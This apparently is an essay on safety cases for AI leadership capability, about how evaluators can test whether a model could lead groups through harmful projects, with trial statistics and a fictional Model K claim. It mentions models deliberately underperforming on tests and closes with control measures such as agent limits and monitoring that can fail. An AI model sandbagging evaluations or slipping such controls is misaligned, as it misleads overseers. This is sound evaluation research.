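Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 5% on a long test suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. This check can fail, as in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), where small models instructed to do badly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Leadership tasks have no guessing score. The closest equivalent is how well groups do without a leader, but an unskilled leader who is trying to do well can also make a group perform worse than that.

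It is more useful to compare the test result with the model's ordinary work. If customers already use the model to manage teams of agents and are satisfied, a poor score on a similar test needs an explanation. The reviewer should ask for the developer's usage data and sales claims along with the test results.

### Help from a person

Anyone misusing a model could remind it of a forgotten rule, as a person did for Luna. Evaluators should therefore repeat a failed test with a human assistant. The assistant could be someone without management experience who spends two hours a week reading the model's notes and asking about anything it seems to have missed.

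Other groups should have the assistant as their only leader. If a person and the assistant leading together get better results than the assistant alone, the assistant adds something even though it cannot lead unaided. A claim of inability should therefore cover the pair.

### A ladder of harmless tasks

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin of safety with easier versions of the dangerous task. Leadership tasks can be made harder with a larger group, a longer project, or more conflict between the members' interests.

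| Harmless task | Group | Duration | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hidden profile task | 3 people | 1 hour | None |
| Transcribe letters for an archive | 6 people | 8 weeks | Members earn bonuses for different spelling rules |
| Put on a local history exhibition | 15 people | 6 months | Families compete for space, and some members have better-paid work elsewhere |
| Renovate a shared sports ground | 40 people from three clubs | 1 year | Each club wants more of the budget and the best hours |

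Suppose experts judge the sports ground to be about as hard as leading a dangerous project. If a model can lead the exhibition but not the sports ground, the developer's claim that it couldn't lead the dangerous project has almost no margin. A claim based on failure at the archive has a larger margin. Evaluators could make the steps in difficulty between tasks meaningful by asking randomly chosen people to lead each task and reporting how many succeed.

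All three kinds of difficulty increase together in the table, so a failure at the exhibition would not show which one caused it. Evaluators could start from the archive and change one feature at a time, for instance by extending the project to six months but keeping six people.

The ladder may also place the danger at the wrong level. Harmless tasks leave out the fear of arrest, which makes a real criminal group harder to lead. But members of such a group may already believe in its goal and need less persuading than volunteers. If three committed specialists would be enough for a particular harm, a model that can lead only small groups could still be dangerous.

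A margin can also disappear quickly. Going from eight weeks to a year takes 2.7 doublings. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would close the gap in about 13 months. With the larger computing budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten that to about eight months. Nobody knows whether leadership improves at a similar rate, so the claim should expire early.

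### Arguing for a dangerous level

There is no agreed level at which leadership ability becomes dangerous. Running a food bank takes the same skill as running a criminal gang, and the harm depends on what the followers can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists several ways to justify a threshold for a capability, including expert judgment, threat modelling, public input and human uplift studies, but describes them as early-stage.

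One approach is to work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose that *N* groups lack only a leader and would use the model as one, and that each has a chance *s* of succeeding if well led. If *q* is the chance that the model leads such a group well enough, the overall risk is at most *N* × *s* × *q*. To keep it below an acceptable level *R*, the developer needs

*q* ≤ *R* / (*N* × *s*).

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period a safety case covers. If there were ten groups and *s* were 0.01 (both values are invented), the model could succeed as a leader at most 1% of the time without exceeding that chance. With only one group the limit would be 10%, and with a hundred it would be 0.1%. Experts could easily disagree that much about the number of groups, so the developer should show how the limit changes with their estimates.

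A developer could also compare the model with help that anyone can already get. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose safety cases often aim to show that they are at least as safe as a human driver. Similarly, a developer could aim to show that groups led by its model do no better than groups with a free management handbook. This comparison avoids estimating how many dangerous groups there are, but it does not establish how much improvement over the handbook would be acceptable.

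### How many failures are enough

Even a model that fails every trial may sometimes succeed. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 trials, the bound is 13.9%, so the results are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. Five attempts with such a model would give a 53% chance of at least one success. The table adds the followers' hours and pay for the eight-week archive project, again at $14.40 an hour.

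| Trials, all failed | Success rate still possible (95% bound) | Followers' hours | Followers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96 | $1,400 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,920 | $28,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 2,784 | $40,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 28,800 | $415,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 288,000 | $4.1 million |

A single failed shop rules out almost no possible success rates. Meeting the 1% limit from the hypothetical risk calculation takes about 300 trials with no successes. With 20 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 13.9% if all fail and about 22% if one succeeds.

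Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Running 20 six-month trials one after another would take ten years, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished. The evaluator could run them all at once, but the results would still take six months. METR has a related problem with its software tests. Someone writing from METR's side agreed that the tests include too few long tasks, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

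Running many groups at once does not make the trials independent. Suppose 300 groups work on 20 projects, with 15 groups per project. If success depends only on the project, the evaluator has in effect 20 trials, and the bound is 13.9% again. When every trial fails, the evaluator cannot tell from the results how much the project matters. The developer has to justify an assumption about this or use more projects.

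Shorter tests can help because a model's chance of completing a project can't exceed its chance of completing the least likely required step. If every long project requires the leader to replace a member who quits, evaluators could stage that situation in 300 groups for a few days each. If the model failed every time, its chance of leading such a project to completion would be below about 1%. This works only if the short test fairly represents the step and no assistant could do the step for the model.

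### A specimen claim

The following claim concerns a fictional Model K, and all its numbers are invented.

> The claim is that Model K cannot lead six paid participants with conflicting interests through an eight-week project, even with a human assistant, and therefore adds no significant risk that people without a leader will carry out a large harmful project. Model K led 60 groups, five on each of 12 projects, and none finished on time. With randomly chosen human leaders, 27 of 60 groups finished, and with only a handbook, 3 of 60 did. Model K used the best of three scaffolds, and a larger computing budget did not help. A version trained on recordings of good leaders led ten more groups, and none finished. The claim assumes that a large harmful project needs at least 20 people for a year, that the followers would be people, and that nobody outside the company can retrain the model. The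 strongest objection is that members of a harmful group may already be committed to its goal and need less leading than paid participants. The claim expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if the company retrains the model, releases its weights or learns of better scaffolding.

A reviewer should accept some of this and reject the rest.

| Part of the case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The projects were feasible | Accept | Groups with human leaders finished 45% of the time |
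| Model K rarely succeeds at them | Accept, with a stated bound | The bound is 4.9% if all 60 groups are independent, but 22% if only the 12 projects count |
| Model K is worse than a handbook | Reject | None of 60 against 3 of 60 could easily be chance |
| Retraining would not help | Reject for now | Ten failures leave a success rate of up to 26% possible |
| An assistant would not help | Reject | No group had a model with an assistant |
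| Model K adds no significant risk | Reject | The case has no estimate of how many groups might use it or what they could do |

The developer also needs to answer its own objection, which it could do by running more groups whose members already care about the goal, such as people transcribing letters from their own families. The assumption that the followers would be people excludes projects that AI agents could carry out, so those need a separate argument.

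The expiry date has a precedent in METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR extrapolated aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered if trends held. It said that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend and that it relied partly on information from OpenAI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case that allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer must prepare a new one. A year seems too long for leadership, because nobody has measured a trend in that ability.

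### Making no claim of inability

A developer could instead assume that its model can lead and argue that it is safe for other reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that inability arguments are "unlikely to be the main focus" of safety cases in the long run, because models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

For leadership, there are strong reasons to do so now. The tests are slow and expensive, there is no agreed level of ability that counts as dangerous, and models can already recruit staff and divide work among agents. A developer can also spend months collecting failures as evidence of inability, only for one success to disprove it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and for leadership one convincing demonstration might be enough to make the risk case.

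The developer would then rely on control, for example by limiting how many agents one customer can run and watching for groups of agents working toward a break-in. But messages that assign tasks look much the same in harmful and ordinary projects. Controls can also fail in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's isolation of its agents did in July 2026. A developer might argue instead that the model would refuse to lead a harmful project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that neither kind of argument had well-established methods, and that the stakes would be higher by the time safety cases depended on them.

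Leadership tests are still useful if the developer drops the claim that a model is unable to lead. If the model can lead ten agents but not a thousand, a limit on the number of agents may be worth having. If its groups fall apart without a human assistant, the developer knows to watch for people who provide that help.

The choice also depends on who holds the weights. Clymer and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls and train away its refusals. A company that publishes the weights therefore has few arguments left besides inability, and its claim has to cover every version of the model that other people might make.
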